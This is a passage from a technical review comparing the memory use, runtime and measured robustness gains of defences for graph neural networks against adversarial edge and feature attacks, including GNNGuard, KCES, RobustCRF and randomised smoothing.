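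*GARNET* instead attributes the memory use to the dense matrix that these defences use during training, and published code supports this explanation. GRB, the software of the Graph Robustness Benchmark, finds the 50 leading patterns with a routine for sparse matrices, which needs little memory. It then multiplies them out into a full matrix of eight-byte numbers in main memory, which would take 229 GB for ogbn-arxiv. The next line converts this matrix to a sparse format, which makes it larger because hardly any entries are zero and the format also stores the position of each nonzero entry. GRB performs all these steps inside the model's forward pass, so it repeats them at every prediction.

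GreatX, another open-source library, builds the full matrix, sets every entry of 0.01 or less to zero, and stores the rest in sparse form. It then converts the result back into a dense matrix on the device that holds the graph, normally the GPU. The GPU therefore still needs 115 GB of memory, however few nonzero entries remain.

A larger card is a less likely explanation for the two results, because GCN-SVD would need roughly 460 GB on ogbn-arxiv if its memory use grew in proportion to the dense matrix. That estimate comes from the 6.3 GB that Jia and colleagues measured on PubMed, which is about four dense matrices. They probably used code that kept the matrix sparse on the larger graph, or ran the defence in main memory. Lee and Park used the DeepRobust library, and one copy of the dense matrix, at four bytes per entry, would have exceeded their card's memory. Their "OOM" result therefore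 applies to one implementation on one card, and is weak evidence about whether low-rank defences can scale.

In fact, GCN-SVD never needs the dense matrix. A GCN layer multiplies the reconstructed matrix UΣVᵀ by a table H of node vectors, and

(UΣVᵀ)H = U(Σ(VᵀH)).

The program multiplies from right to left, starting with VᵀH, which has only 50 rows, so it never creates a matrix with N² entries. Self-loops and degree scaling can be handled in the same way. The predictions are identical, apart from rounding, to those computed with the N² matrix. On ogbn-arxiv, U and V together take 68 MB.

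Other low-rank defences build on this idea. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* learns d numbers per node instead of a whole adjacency matrix. With d = 50, that is about a million learned values on PubMed rather than 389 million. GARNET uses the leading patterns as coordinates and builds a new sparse graph by connecting each node to its k nearest neighbours. It ran on ogbn-products, whose dense matrix would take 24 TB.

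Missing results also affect how the remaining methods look. Lee and Park compared five defences and their own GPR-GAE on PubMed, using a transfer attack with a 50% budget. GPR-GAE came first with 72.0%, followed by GOOD-AT, which trains detectors to recognise adversarial edges, with 68.9%, and GCN-SVD with 61.4%. GOOD-AT and GCN-SVD both ran out of memory (OOM) on ogbn-arxiv, so GPR-GAE's lead there is only over methods that had done worse than these two on PubMed. An "OOM" entry is a missing value and gives no information about robustness.

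### Trading time for memory

A program that exceeds the memory limit can often do the same work in smaller pieces. GreatX could rebuild 1,000 rows of the ogbn-arxiv matrix at a time, keep the entries above 0.01 and delete the rest before continuing. Each block would take 0.68 GB, and the number of multiplications would stay the same. The remaining entries would still have to fit in memory, and the model would have to accept sparse input.

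Checkpointing reduces the memory needed for gradients by discarding some intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass, which takes roughly one extra forward pass. Geisler and colleagues used it for Soft Medoid and Soft Median on ogbn-arxiv, and for every model on ogbn-products. Storing numbers in two bytes instead of four also halves the memory, without any recomputation, but it reduces precision. One dense ogbn-arxiv matrix would then take 57 GB, so an 80 GB card could hold only one copy.

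Mini-batching processes a few nodes or edges at a time. It suits GPR-GAE because the network scores edges separately once it has encoded the nodes. For each edge, it joins the encodings of the two nodes in both orders, producing two vectors of 2,048 numbers each. These vectors take up about 19 GB for all of ogbn-arxiv. Lee and Park trained on a random 1% of the edges in each epoch and cleaned the test graph in batches, and they report that GPR-GAE then fits on a 24 GB card. Batching does not change the cleaned graph, but sampling edges during training may change what the network learns.

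Mini-batching works less well for an ordinary GNN, because a prediction for one node depends on its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. Nodes in ogbn-arxiv have an average of 14 neighbours, so a single prediction with three layers can involve over 2,700 nodes. Different batches also share many of these nodes, so the program computes the same vectors repeatedly.

PPRGo, a GNN designed for very large graphs, limits this growth. It prepares a short list of the most relevant nodes for each node in advance and combines them in a single step, so the memory for a batch depends on the length of the lists and barely on the size of the graph. Geisler and colleagues added the Soft Median to PPRGo and used an 11 GB graphics card to run it on a graph of 111 million papers. A dense matrix for that graph would take 49 million GB.

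Batching can make a defence's robustness harder to measure. A gradient-based adaptive attack on GPR-GAE has to hold the vectors of all edges in memory at once, so Lee and Park tested GPR-GAE on ogbn-arxiv only with transfer attacks.

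## Measured runtime and what is included in it

A defence that fits in memory may still take too long to be useful. Researchers measure runtime as wall-clock time, the time that elapses when particular code runs on a particular machine. Published times for the same defence on the same graph can differ a hundredfold, partly because researchers start and stop the clock at different points and partly because they use different implementations.

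### From one epoch to a full search

The smallest quantity that papers call runtime is the time for one epoch, in which the model processes the training data once and updates its weights. The training times that Eliasof and colleagues measured for CSGNN and Pro-GNN on Cora are of this kind. If an epoch takes t seconds, training lasts E epochs and the defence first needs P seconds of preprocessing, a full training run takes

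P + E·t

seconds. Someone who doesn't yet know the best settings has to repeat the run for each of C configurations, which takes C(P + E·t) seconds, or P + C·E·t if all of them can share the preprocessing. An inference pass, in which the trained model makes one set of predictions, is a separate quantity, and its importance depends on how often the user needs new predictions.

Which of two defences is faster can depend on whether training or inference is timed. With 200 epochs each, CSGNN would train on Cora in about 2 seconds and Pro-GNN in 336. But Pro-GNN's inference pass is about 5 milliseconds shorter, so its total time would be lower after about 67,500 passes over an unchanged graph.

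The number of epochs often varies between runs because of early stopping, which ends training when results on validation nodes no longer improve. Zhang and Zitnik allowed GNNGuard 200 epochs but stopped training after 10 in a row without improvement. Jia and colleagues instead timed a fixed 200 epochs plus any preprocessing. On PubMed, their plain GCN took 2.30 seconds and KCES took 6.40 seconds, so scoring and deleting the edges takes about 4 seconds.

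The 6.40 seconds do not include the time spent choosing how many edges to delete. Jia and colleagues tried deleting between 10% and 90% of the edges and kept the percentage that worked best on the validation nodes. In steps of ten percentage points, this search requires scoring the edges once and training nine GCNs, which takes about 25 seconds in total.

### Nine defences under one procedure

Ngo and colleagues timed nine defences using the same procedure on NVIDIA A40 graphics cards with 44 GB of memory. For every graph except ogbn-arxiv, they used five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. On each split, they trained every configuration of a model on the unattacked graph and kept the one that did best on the validation nodes. They then trained that configuration three more times and attacked it. If the search or an attack on one split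 needed more than 120 hours, they stopped and recorded "OOR" (out of resource).

The study reports 453,461 training runs, but the rows of its tables add up to 432,560, about 5% fewer. The total for the settings search also includes a column that only lists the number of configurations, and the total for the attacks includes 6,750 planned runs that did not take place. Nearly four in five runs were part of the settings search.

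Four of the defences are new here. NoisyGNN adds random noise to the hidden vectors. ElasticGNN, like RUNG, replaces the average over neighbours with a more robust rule. GRAND trains on several copies of the node features, each with some removed at random, and penalises differences between the resulting predictions. GCORN constrains the weight matrices so that a small change in the input cannot grow much from layer to layer.

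The table gives the average time of one training run. The last column is an estimate, the PubMed time multiplied by the number of configurations.

| Defence | One run, Cora | One run, PubMed | Configurations per split | Search on one PubMed split (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyGNN | 0.77 s | 2.13 s | 36 | 77 seconds |
| GNNGuard | 1.91 s | 4.39 s | 48 | 3.5 minutes |
| RobustGCN | 3.95 s | 5.54 s | 324 | 30 minutes |
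| ElasticGNN | 5.03 s | 8.57 s | 1,296 | 3.1 hours |
| GARNET with a GCN | 2.56 s | 25.81 s | 48 | 21 minutes |
| GRAND | 6.46 s | 93.48 s | 4,374 | 114 hours |
| RUNG | 130.52 s | 4,265 s | 216 | 256 hours |
| GCORN | 54.99 s | 4,605 s | 27 | 35 hours |
| GCN-Jaccard | 1.24 s | not given | 6 | – |

In their discussion, Ngo and colleagues call RUNG the slowest defence by a wide margin. That is true on Cora, but GCORN took longer on PubMed and on Squirrel and Chameleon, two graphs of linked Wikipedia pages. On PubMed, the difference was 340 seconds and RUNG's times varied by ±2,279 seconds, so the two were practically tied.

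Early stopping probably explains much of this variation. RobustGCN took 3.95 seconds to train on Cora but 0.87 seconds on CiteSeer, a citation graph with more nodes. RUNG took 131 seconds on Cora but 46 on Squirrel, which has more than 40 times as many edges. The best configuration also differs from graph to graph, and a model with more layers takes longer per epoch. These averages are useful for planning but are a poor guide to how a method's running time grows with graph size.

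### The cost of finding the settings

Including search time changes how the defences rank by runtime. GRAND trains 49 times faster than GCORN on PubMed, but its search takes more than three times as long as GCORN's. For all five splits, GRAND's search would take nearly 24 days on one card, and NoisyGNN's about six minutes. These search times are rough estimates because they assume that every configuration takes as long as the average run.

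The number of configurations depends on the researchers' choices as well as the method. Ngo and colleagues tried three values for each of GRAND's four settings, which multiplied the number of configurations by 81. With those settings fixed at published values, 54 configurations would remain and the search would take about 1.4 hours. *GARNET* gives a rule for choosing the number of leading patterns, about ten per topic, so users need not search for it. Ngo and colleagues tried both 50 and 500, which doubled the number of runs.

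A longer search does not necessarily improve robustness. Ngo and colleagues chose settings by their results on the unattacked graph, so GRAND's 114-hour search optimised clean accuracy. Choosing settings for robustness would take longer still, because it would also require attacking each configuration. *GARNET* compromised by tuning the competing defences against a weak attack and keeping those settings for stronger ones.

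Measuring robustness to poisoning also requires many training runs. In Ngo and colleagues' procedure, the attacker alters the graph for one target node at a time, and the defence retrains on each altered graph. With 50 targets and three runs each, every combination of split, attack and budget requires 150 training runs. Their count of runs appears to exclude these.

On PubMed, 150 runs take 11 minutes for GNNGuard and 192 hours for GCORN. This probably explains why GCORN is marked "OOR" on PubMed instead of having a robustness result, although its search would fit within the 120-hour limit. RUNG is also marked "OOR", but its search alone would exceed the limit. A defence can therefore be missing from a robustness comparison simply because it is slow.

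### Two training times for GNNGuard on PubMed

Jia and colleagues measured a runtime of 415.23 seconds for GNNGuard on PubMed, 95 times the 4.39 seconds that Ngo and colleagues measured. The setups differed in at least two ways. Jia and colleagues always ran 200 epochs, while Ngo and colleagues stopped early. Jia and colleagues also trained on a graph that Metattack had altered with a 10% budget, but the attack increased the number of edges by at most a tenth.

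Early stopping is unlikely to explain the 95-fold difference between GNNGuard's two measured runtimes, 415 and 4.39 seconds. GNNGuard has no separate preprocessing, so 415 seconds for 200 epochs is about 2.1 seconds per epoch. At that speed, only two epochs would fit in 4.39 seconds, and the 11-epoch minimum under Zhang and Zitnik's stopping rule would take 23 seconds. If the faster measurement covered at least 11 epochs, its epochs were at least five times as fast on average.

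A difference in hardware would presumably affect other defences too. Two of them appear in both papers, and their times are close.

| Defence on PubMed | Early stopping, A40 card | 200 epochs plus preprocessing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyGNN | 2.13 s | 2.68 s | 1.3 |
| RobustGCN | 5.54 s | 9.56 s | 1.7 |
| GNNGuard | 4.39 s | 415.23 s | 95 |

The machine, the number of epochs and all other differences together change the runtime of these two defences by less than a factor of two. Most of the remaining difference for GNNGuard must come from something specific to it, such as its code or settings.

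Jia and colleagues' program seems to have stored the whole adjacency matrix even for a plain GCN, which used 1,484 MB on PubMed. One dense matrix for that dataset takes 1,483 MB, if a megabyte is 1,048,576 bytes. GNNGuard used 9,689 MB, enough for six and a half such matrices, which is hard to explain if it compares only connected nodes. But RobustGCN used 8,950 MB and finished in under ten seconds, so dense matrices on a graphics card don't have to be slow.

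The measured 2.1 seconds per epoch would make sense if the program compared all pairs of nodes on the machine's main processor. In the first layer, this takes 19,717² × 500, or about 1.9 × 10¹¹, multiplications per epoch. A few cores of a main processor might complete a hundred billion multiplications a second, so this would take them 1.9 seconds, while a graphics card that completes ten trillion a second would take 0.02 seconds. The program would also be repeating much of this work, since the raw features never change and the first layer's similarities could be computed once and stored.

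The times from Ngo and colleagues look more like those of a program that compares only connected nodes. Comparing all pairs takes about 18 times as many multiplications on PubMed as on Cora, but GNNGuard's training time rose only from 1.91 seconds on Cora to 4.39 seconds on PubMed. Ngo and colleagues took code from DeepRobust, GreatX and the defences' own repositories, so the two papers may well report times for different programs under the same name.

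The difference in epochs is therefore established, and a general difference in speed between the machines is an unlikely cause, given the comparison with NoisyGNN and RobustGCN. All-pairs comparison on the CPU is consistent with both the runtime and the memory use, but it remains a hypothesis. A single run with a profiler, which records how long a program spends on each step, could test it.

### GNNGuard on larger graphs

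The reported times are much longer on ogbn-arxiv, where *GARNET* reports more than two hours for GNNGuard and 40 minutes for GARNET. On ogbn-products, GNNGuard takes more than 11 hours and GARNET takes 4 hours. These end-to-end times were measured on a machine with eight 11 GB cards and one 48 GB card.

GNNGuard's running time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of edges, and ogbn-arxiv has 26 times as many edges as PubMed. Scaling up the 4.39 seconds gives about two minutes, and the 415 seconds about three hours. The two-hour figure is much closer to the second estimate. However, all-pairs comparison cannot explain all the times in *GARNET*, because the full table of similarities for ogbn-products would take 24 TB.

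The runs probably also differed in number of epochs, model size or both, which the end-to-end times do not show. ogbn-products has 53 times as many edges as ogbn-arxiv, but GNNGuard took at most about six times as long on it. Without the time per epoch, a reader cannot tell how much of the two hours is due to GNNGuard's own calculations.

The order of the two defences is also reversed. On PubMed, Ngo and colleagues trained GNNGuard about six times as fast as GARNET, while on ogbn-arxiv GARNET was three times as fast as GNNGuard. Graph size does not obviously explain the reversal, since the time bounds of both methods are close to linear. GARNET's settings should have made it slower on the larger graph, because it used 500 leading patterns on ogbn-arxiv and only 50 on PubMed in its own paper. A slow implementation of GNNGuard is a more likely cause.

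Zhang and Zitnik set GNNGuard's threshold for cutting an edge to 0.5, but the experiments in *GARNET* used 0.1. A different threshold can change how many edges remain, which can affect accuracy and, if the program skips deleted edges, runtime.

Jia and colleagues report that GNNGuard reaches 66.45% accuracy on the unattacked ogbn-arxiv, about one point below a plain GCN, but they give no running time. As with GCN-SVD, scaling up the memory they measured on PubMed gives far more than one graphics card holds, in this case over 700 GB, so they probably ran the larger graph differently. The 415 seconds on PubMed therefore can't safely be used to predict how long their ogbn-arxiv run took.

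In *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (2024), Hu, Huang and colleagues could not run a graph transformer, a GNN based on attention, on ogbn-arxiv because one calculation of the nodes' positions needed 214 GiB of memory. The original tests of GNNGuard would not have revealed this problem, because a table of every pair of the 31,971 nodes that Zhang and Zitnik used takes only 4.1 GB.

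### What one timing says about a method

Pro-GNN's runtime is known to depend on how it computes the singular value decomposition. *GARNET* estimated that ten runs of Pro-GNN on PubMed would take 30 days, or three days per run. On the advice of Pro-GNN's developers, it then replaced the full decomposition with one that computes only the leading singular values and vectors. Jia and colleagues later measured about two hours for Pro-GNN on PubMed, 35 times faster than the three-day estimate. Their number of epochs and their machine may also have contributed to the difference.

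A fast timing is stronger evidence about a method than a slow one. If a program implements GNNGuard correctly and trains it on PubMed in 4.39 seconds, the method needs no more time than that on the same machine with the same settings. If a program takes 415 seconds, a better one might still be much faster. The fast run must also reach the expected accuracy, because a program can save time by stopping too soon or leaving out part of the method.

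This affects claims that one defence is faster than another. Jia and colleagues measured KCES as 65 times as fast as GNNGuard. But the two published times for GNNGuard differ by a factor of 95, and the lower one is less than the 6.40 seconds for KCES. The comparison shows that their KCES program was faster than their GNNGuard program, but not which method needs less time. The 2,000-fold difference between RUNG and NoisyGNN on PubMed is more likely to reflect the methods themselves, though better code could still reduce it.

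Timing a plain GCN on the same machine helps separate the defence's effect on runtime from the hardware's. Jia and colleagues did this, and in their measurements GNNGuard took 180 times as long as the GCN.

An operator who plans to run an existing program unchanged should go by that program's running time, even if the method could be much faster. For someone prepared to rewrite the code, the 415 seconds is a reason to look for the slow step.

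## Defences that need no retraining

Training takes up much of the runtime of defences such as Pro-GNN and GRAND, so a defence that needs no retraining is appealing. However, researchers use "no retraining" to mean several different things, and a defence can meet one of these definitions and still require its user to train many models.

### Four claims behind one phrase

A *training-free* defence has no learned parameters of its own. GCN-Jaccard, for example, only compares the Jaccard similarity of each edge's two nodes, computed from their features, with a threshold. The classifier that receives the cleaned graph may still need training.

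Some researchers use "no retraining" to mean only that a defence avoids adversarial training, in which every training step includes an attack on the model. Such a defence can still be slow. Pro-GNN avoids adversarial training, but it took two hours on PubMed.

A *post-hoc* defence leaves a trained model unchanged and works on its inputs or outputs. An operator who cannot retrain the model needs this kind of defence.

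A *reusable* defence does not have to be run again when the graph or the attack changes. Many post-hoc defences are not reusable, because they have to process each new version of the graph.

### KCES and its hidden training runs

Jia and colleagues describe KCES, which deletes the edges with the most influence on a complexity score, as training-free and free of retraining. They contrast it with "costly retraining procedures such as adversarial training", so they seem to mean that it learns no weights and never attacks a model. Both are true, although KCES does use K-means to sort the nodes into groups.

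As Jia and colleagues tested it, KCES is not post-hoc, because a GCN still has to be trained on the cleaned graph. Choosing what share of the edges to delete also takes a separate training run for each value tried.

The published time of 6.40 seconds on PubMed excludes this search. Trying nine values from 10% to 90% takes 24.8 seconds in total, with 4.1 for scoring the edges and 20.7 for training. Jia and colleagues do not give the step size they used, but in a separate experiment they varied the share in steps of five percentage points. Using those steps for the search would require training 17 GCNs and take 43 seconds.

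The timings also leave out the search for every other method's settings, such as GCN-Jaccard's threshold and GCN-SVD's number of patterns, so the omission doesn't necessarily favour KCES. However, a user who expects to avoid repeated training will still train about nine models.

KCES is not reusable either. Its scores depend on the edges and features of one graph, so a changed graph needs new scores. The search chooses the share of edges to delete using validation nodes from the attacked graph, which adapts KCES to an attack that has already happened. This is reasonable against poisoning, but the chosen share may suit the next attack badly. Deleting too many edges may do only limited harm. The search removes at least 10% of the edges, or 4,434 on PubMed, and on the unattacked graph KCES still reached 86.17% accuracy, compared with 85.72% for a plain GCN.

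A post-hoc version would be easy to build. The operator would clean the altered graph and give it to a GCN trained earlier. Comparing nine shares would then require nine prediction passes, which take milliseconds, instead of nine training runs. However, the GCN would receive graphs with far fewer edges than the one it was trained on. Jia and colleagues tested only attacks made before training, so the accuracy of this version is unknown.

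### Reusing a defence on another graph

Purifiers such as GPR-GAE use a separately trained network to remove false edges. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, object that this network must be retrained for each new task, with newly generated attacks. Their method, ProGAP, trains an edge detector once, on a large graph altered by the PGD attack, and then keeps it fixed. The graph can be PubMed or a network of products for sale.

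On a new graph, ProGAP looks for two kinds of node that attackers tend to exploit, those with few neighbours and those that differ from their neighbours. Each kind has its own learned vector, called a prompt, which ProGAP adds to the features of those nodes and of others connected mainly to them. Training adjusts the two prompts, their weights and a new classifier, but not the detector.

On PubMed this took 10.11 seconds, compared with 53.46 for GPR-GAE. Xue and colleagues call these total times but do not say whether the totals include training the detector. The prompts appear to be necessary. Under a gradient-based attack on Cora with a 25% budget, removing the prompt for nodes that differ from their neighbours lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 69.9%. So only the detector can be reused, and each new graph still needs a short training run.

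### RobustCRF

RobustCRF, which Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Post-Hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields*, does leave the trained model alone. It rests on the assumption that similar graphs should receive similar predictions. The program makes slightly altered copies of the graph, runs the model on each, and moves the original prediction towards the predictions for the copies. A conditional random field, a statistical model of related outputs, leads to the update rule

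Ỹₐ ← [σYₐ + (1 − σ) Σ gₐᵦỸᵦ] / [σ + (1 − σ) Σ gₐᵦ].

Yₐ is the model's original prediction for graph a, Ỹᵦ is the current prediction for an altered copy b, and gₐᵦ measures how similar the two are. The sums run over L random copies. The setting σ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the original prediction counts.

The first iteration uses the model's raw predictions for the copies. In a second iteration, those predictions must already have been updated once, so each copy needs L copies of its own. Abbahaddou and colleagues give the number of model calls as Lᴷ for K iterations. They used L = 5 and K = 2, so this is 25 calls, or 31 including the original graph and the first five copies. The table shows their average inference times in seconds.

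| Copies L | No iterations | 1 iteration | 2 iterations | All model calls for 2 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.99 | 16.40 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 3.24 | 58.28 | 111 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 5.86 | 224.86 | 421 |

With two iterations, each call takes about 0.53 seconds in all three rows. This is suspiciously long. The paper does not name the graph used for these timings, but a GCN should need only milliseconds for a pass over even the largest graph in its experiments, which has 31,971 nodes. Creating the copies probably takes most of the time, in which case better code could make RobustCRF much faster.

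The gains in accuracy were mostly small. In the following results, the PGD attack changes node features, while the DICE attack deletes edges within topics and adds edges between topics. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

| Graph | Attack | GCN | GCN with RobustCRF | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | PGD | 74.86% | 75.17% | 0.31 |
| Cora | PGD | 76.38% | 76.41% | 0.03 |
| ogbn-arxiv, part | PGD | 50.24% | 50.10% | −0.14 |
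| Cora | DICE | 81.87% | 82.44% | 0.57 |
| CiteSeer | DICE | 71.76% | 71.48% | −0.28 |
| PolBlogs | DICE | 87.14% | 90.46% | 3.32 |

On PubMed, the gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.65 points without RobustCRF and 0.91 with it. The result for PolBlogs is much clearer. The gain on Texas, a graph of only 183 nodes, is bigger at 9.2 points but misleading, because RobustCRF raised accuracy there by 9.7 points even without an attack.

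Some attacks did too little damage for a defence to recover much accuracy. DICE lowered the GCN's accuracy by 8.0 points on PolBlogs but by only 1.6 on Cora, and on CiteSeer the GCN was more accurate after the attack. On PubMed, however, PGD lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and RobustCRF recovered only about a tenth of that. RobustCRF's settings may be one reason. With σ = 0.9, five copies and similarities of at most 1, the original prediction keeps at least 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, of the weight, so the copies can change a label only where the model was already fairly unsure.

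Abbahaddou's thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, repeats these accuracy results and describes RobustCRF as feasible "even for large graphs" because a few iterations are often enough. It also suggests using the most harmful copies instead of random ones, but reports no test of this. The evidence for RobustCRF therefore seems to come from one set of experiments, in which the largest graph showed no gain under PGD.

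### Randomised smoothing

RobustCRF becomes randomised smoothing, an older method, if σ is 0, all similarities are 1 and there is only one iteration. In randomised smoothing, the model classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph, and the method outputs the most frequent label. This requires many predictions but can provide a certificate, a guarantee that no attack within a stated budget changes the label.

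Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) adapted the method to graphs in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*. The usual noise, which flips every possible edge with the same probability, works poorly here. Even a probability of 1% would add about 79,000 random edges to Cora ML, or 28 per node in a graph where nodes have 6 neighbours on average. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore delete existing edges with high probability and add new ones with very low probability.

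To derive the guarantee in a simple case, suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.4 and adds none, and the graph that the operator received contains r false edges. All r false edges are gone from a share 0.4ʳ of the noisy copies, and these copies have the same distribution as noisy copies of the clean graph. Let q be the share of all votes that go against the winning label. Even if all of those votes came from copies without false edges, they would make up at most q/0.4ʳ of the votes on the clean graph. If this bound is below one half, the clean graph has the same label as the attacked one.

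The operator can only estimate q from a sample. If all n votes agree, q is below about 4.6/n with 99% confidence. The table gives the largest r that this best case allows. Its running times assume one millisecond per pass and exclude the time taken to create the copies.

| Unanimous votes | False edges covered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 7 | 10 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 17 minutes |

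Each additional edge requires 2.5 times as many votes, so the computation grows quickly as the guarantee gets stronger. But one pass classifies every node, so the same votes can be used for the whole graph.

Bojchevski and colleagues used a million samples on Cora ML and PubMed. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020), which introduced Soft Medoid, used 10,000. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) used 1,000 samples to choose the label and 10,000 to certify it. Each of its node classification experiments covered five smoothed models and took 1.6 hours on average, or about 19 minutes per model.

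*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) also describes exact certificates, which need no sampling and do not depend on a confidence level. Computing them involves considering every way of keeping k of the nodes that can influence a prediction and deleting the others. With 30 such nodes and k = 5, there are 142,506 possibilities. The method groups equivalent deletions to reduce the work, but more computation still yields more certificates.

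The guarantee in the example covers only false edges that are already in the graph. If the operator starts from a clean graph, the same noise cannot certify a label against even one edge that an attacker might add, because it removes that edge in only 40% of the copies and the model could predict any label in the other 60%. Noise that also adds some random edges helps, but Bojchevski and colleagues still found added edges the hardest change to certify, and concluded that none of the GNNs they tested was really robust to changes in the graph's structure. Their certificates also assume a fixed model, so they cover evasion but not poisoning.

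Smoothing can be applied to a trained model without retraining, because its certificates are valid however the model was trained. But a model trained only on the full graph may classify copies with many missing edges badly, and smoothing cannot certify a prediction unless a clear majority of the copies agree on it. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore trained their models on noisy graphs, and an operator who wants useful certificates may have to retrain too.

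### When a one-time cost pays off

KCES does its work before prediction, while RobustCRF and smoothing add work to every prediction. Let F be the one-time cost and c the extra cost of each prediction pass. After n passes, the first approach has cost F and the second n·c, so the one-time cost is lower when

n > F/c.

For an operator who already has a trained GCN for PubMed, KCES with a nine-value search takes a one-time F = 24.8 seconds, while RobustCRF adds c = 16.40 − 0.26 = 16.14 seconds to every pass. F/c is about 1.5, so KCES takes less total time from the second pass onwards. Both papers used the same type of graphics card, but the comparison is rough because RobustCRF's timings may come from a different graph.

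If a graph never changes, the operator can store the labels after one pass, and RobustCRF is about nine seconds faster than KCES. Repeated passes make sense when the connections stay fixed but the features change, as with accounts whose activity the operator updates every hour. Over a year of hourly passes, RobustCRF would add 39 hours of computation, compared with 24.8 seconds for KCES. The KCES figure assumes that the cleaned graph remains suitable as the features change, which may not hold because KCES also uses the features to score edges.

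When the edges change daily, the operator has to clean the graph daily, and n becomes the number of passes per day. The table shows how many passes are needed before KCES takes less time. The last two columns assume one millisecond per model call, which is much faster than the published timing for RobustCRF.

| Work after each change | F | RobustCRF as timed | RobustCRF, fast code | Smoothing, 1,000 votes |
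|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the graph, keep the model | 4.1 s | 1 | 137 | 5 |
| Clean the graph, train one GCN | 6.4 s | 1 | 214 | 7 |
| Clean the graph, search nine values | 24.8 s | 2 | 827 | 25 |

If an operator runs one pass and one new search a day, KCES always takes more total time than RobustCRF. After a year, KCES has taken 2.5 hours and RobustCRF 1.6. If the operator keeps the old share of edges to delete and trains only one GCN, KCES is faster from the first day. The implementation affects the result even more. With a fast version of RobustCRF, the operator would need to make a prediction about every two minutes before KCES with a daily search took less time overall.

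Total time also doesn't show when the work takes place. KCES can run overnight, whereas users of RobustCRF in its published form must wait 16 seconds for each new set of predictions. But daily cleaning can't remove false edges that an attacker adds an hour later, while a defence that runs with every prediction processes the current graph. The formula also doesn't account for which attacks each defence covers. KCES is meant only for attacks on edges and offers little protection against changes to features.

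### Reasons other than time

A post-hoc defence can be worth its running time when retraining is impossible. A bank may be unable to share the transactions behind its model, or may have deleted them. RobustCRF and smoothing can still work because they need only the model's outputs. But they don't remove the need for data entirely, because a user needs labelled examples to choose σ reliably. Abbahaddou and colleagues used different values for different graphs, from 0.5 to 0.9 against feature attacks.

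The same applies to a model that another company supplies. Abbahaddou and colleagues argue that defences that change the training are of no use in real applications, where pre-trained models have become standard. The argument is less convincing for a GCN that trains in seconds on a citation graph than for a large model or one whose weights the supplier keeps secret. If the supplier charges per call, though, RobustCRF multiplies the bill by 31, and smoothing with 1,000 votes multiplies it by 1,000.

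Some organisations also have to test and approve a model again whenever it changes. None of the papers on these defences estimates how long this takes, but it could easily take longer than the computation. If approval took eight hours, F for KCES with a full search would rise from 24.8 seconds to just over eight hours, and RobustCRF as timed would take less total time for the first 1,785 passes, or 74 days of hourly predictions.

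This saving applies only if the organisation approves the model separately from the system around it. RobustCRF leaves the weights unchanged but alters the predictions, and its random copies can produce different labels on two runs unless the program fixes the random seed. On unattacked PubMed it changed the GCN's average accuracy by 0.04 points, but some nodes' labels may still have changed. An organisation that approves decisions rather than weights would have to repeat its tests for a post-hoc defence as well.

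## Robustness gain and the strength of the attack behind it

Researchers can measure a defence's time and memory use without an attacker, but to measure its robustness gain they have to choose an attack, a budget, a set of target nodes and an undefended baseline. Each choice can change the measured gain by many percentage points, so any comparison of the gain with time and memory use also depends on these choices.

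### How the choices change the gain

Suppose the budget allows a set B of altered graphs. In the worst case, the gain is

min acc(defended, G′) − min acc(undefended, G′),

where acc is accuracy and each minimum runs over every graph G′ in B. Except at tiny budgets, nobody can check all these graphs. Researchers use the lowest accuracy that an attack happens to find for each model, so the measured gain can be too high or too low. A transfer attack tends to make it too high, because only the baseline faces an attack designed for it.

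Ngo and colleagues ran seven attacks on PubMed that each changed one edge per target after training. Three of them have not been described yet. FGA changes the edge with the largest gradient, SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target, and GOttack considers only nodes with certain structural roles. As a check, the researchers also wrote a nearly random attack that adds or removes an edge at random but favours well-connected nodes when adding. The table shows the percentage of targets that each model misclassified.

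| Attack | GCN | GNNGuard | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly random | 10.9% | 6.5% | 4.4 |
| PR-BCD | 29.6% | 4.3% | 25.3 |
| Nettack | 33.7% | 2.9% | 30.8 |
| SGA | 34.3% | 3.5% | 30.8 |
| PGD | 34.1% | 2.5% | 31.6 |
| FGA | 35.6% | 3.6% | 32.0 |
| GOttack | 35.9% | 3.1% | 32.8 |

The nearly random attack did the least harm to the GCN and the most to GNNGuard. The differences in the GNNGuard column are small compared with the spread between runs, but six optimised attacks should still do more harm than an almost random one. Their failure to do so suggests that they did not exploit GNNGuard's weak points. Using the most harmful attack on each model gives a gain of about 29 points, which a better attack on GNNGuard would reduce.

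The gain also depends on the attack budget. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, Lee and Park attacked GPR-GAE on Cora with an adaptive version of PR-BCD. As the budget rose from 0.1 to 0.5, accuracy with GPR-GAE fell from 75.6% to 61.3%, but the undefended GCN lost accuracy faster, so the gain over it rose from 15.5 to 32.0 points.

Well-connected targets are harder to attack with a fixed number of changes. Ngo and colleagues ran three attacks on four undefended models and found average misclassification rates of 88% for Cora papers with one neighbour and 6% for those with 14. Many researchers follow the original Nettack tests, choosing some targets by the model's confidence and others at random, which yields few well-connected nodes. When Ngo and colleagues deliberately included such nodes on PubMed, the success rate of PR-BCD with three changes fell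 by 26 percentage points. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues instead allowed more changes at nodes with more neighbours. They found that the number of changes needed to mislead the model is usually proportional to the number of neighbours, so attacks can still succeed on well-connected nodes if they are allowed enough changes.

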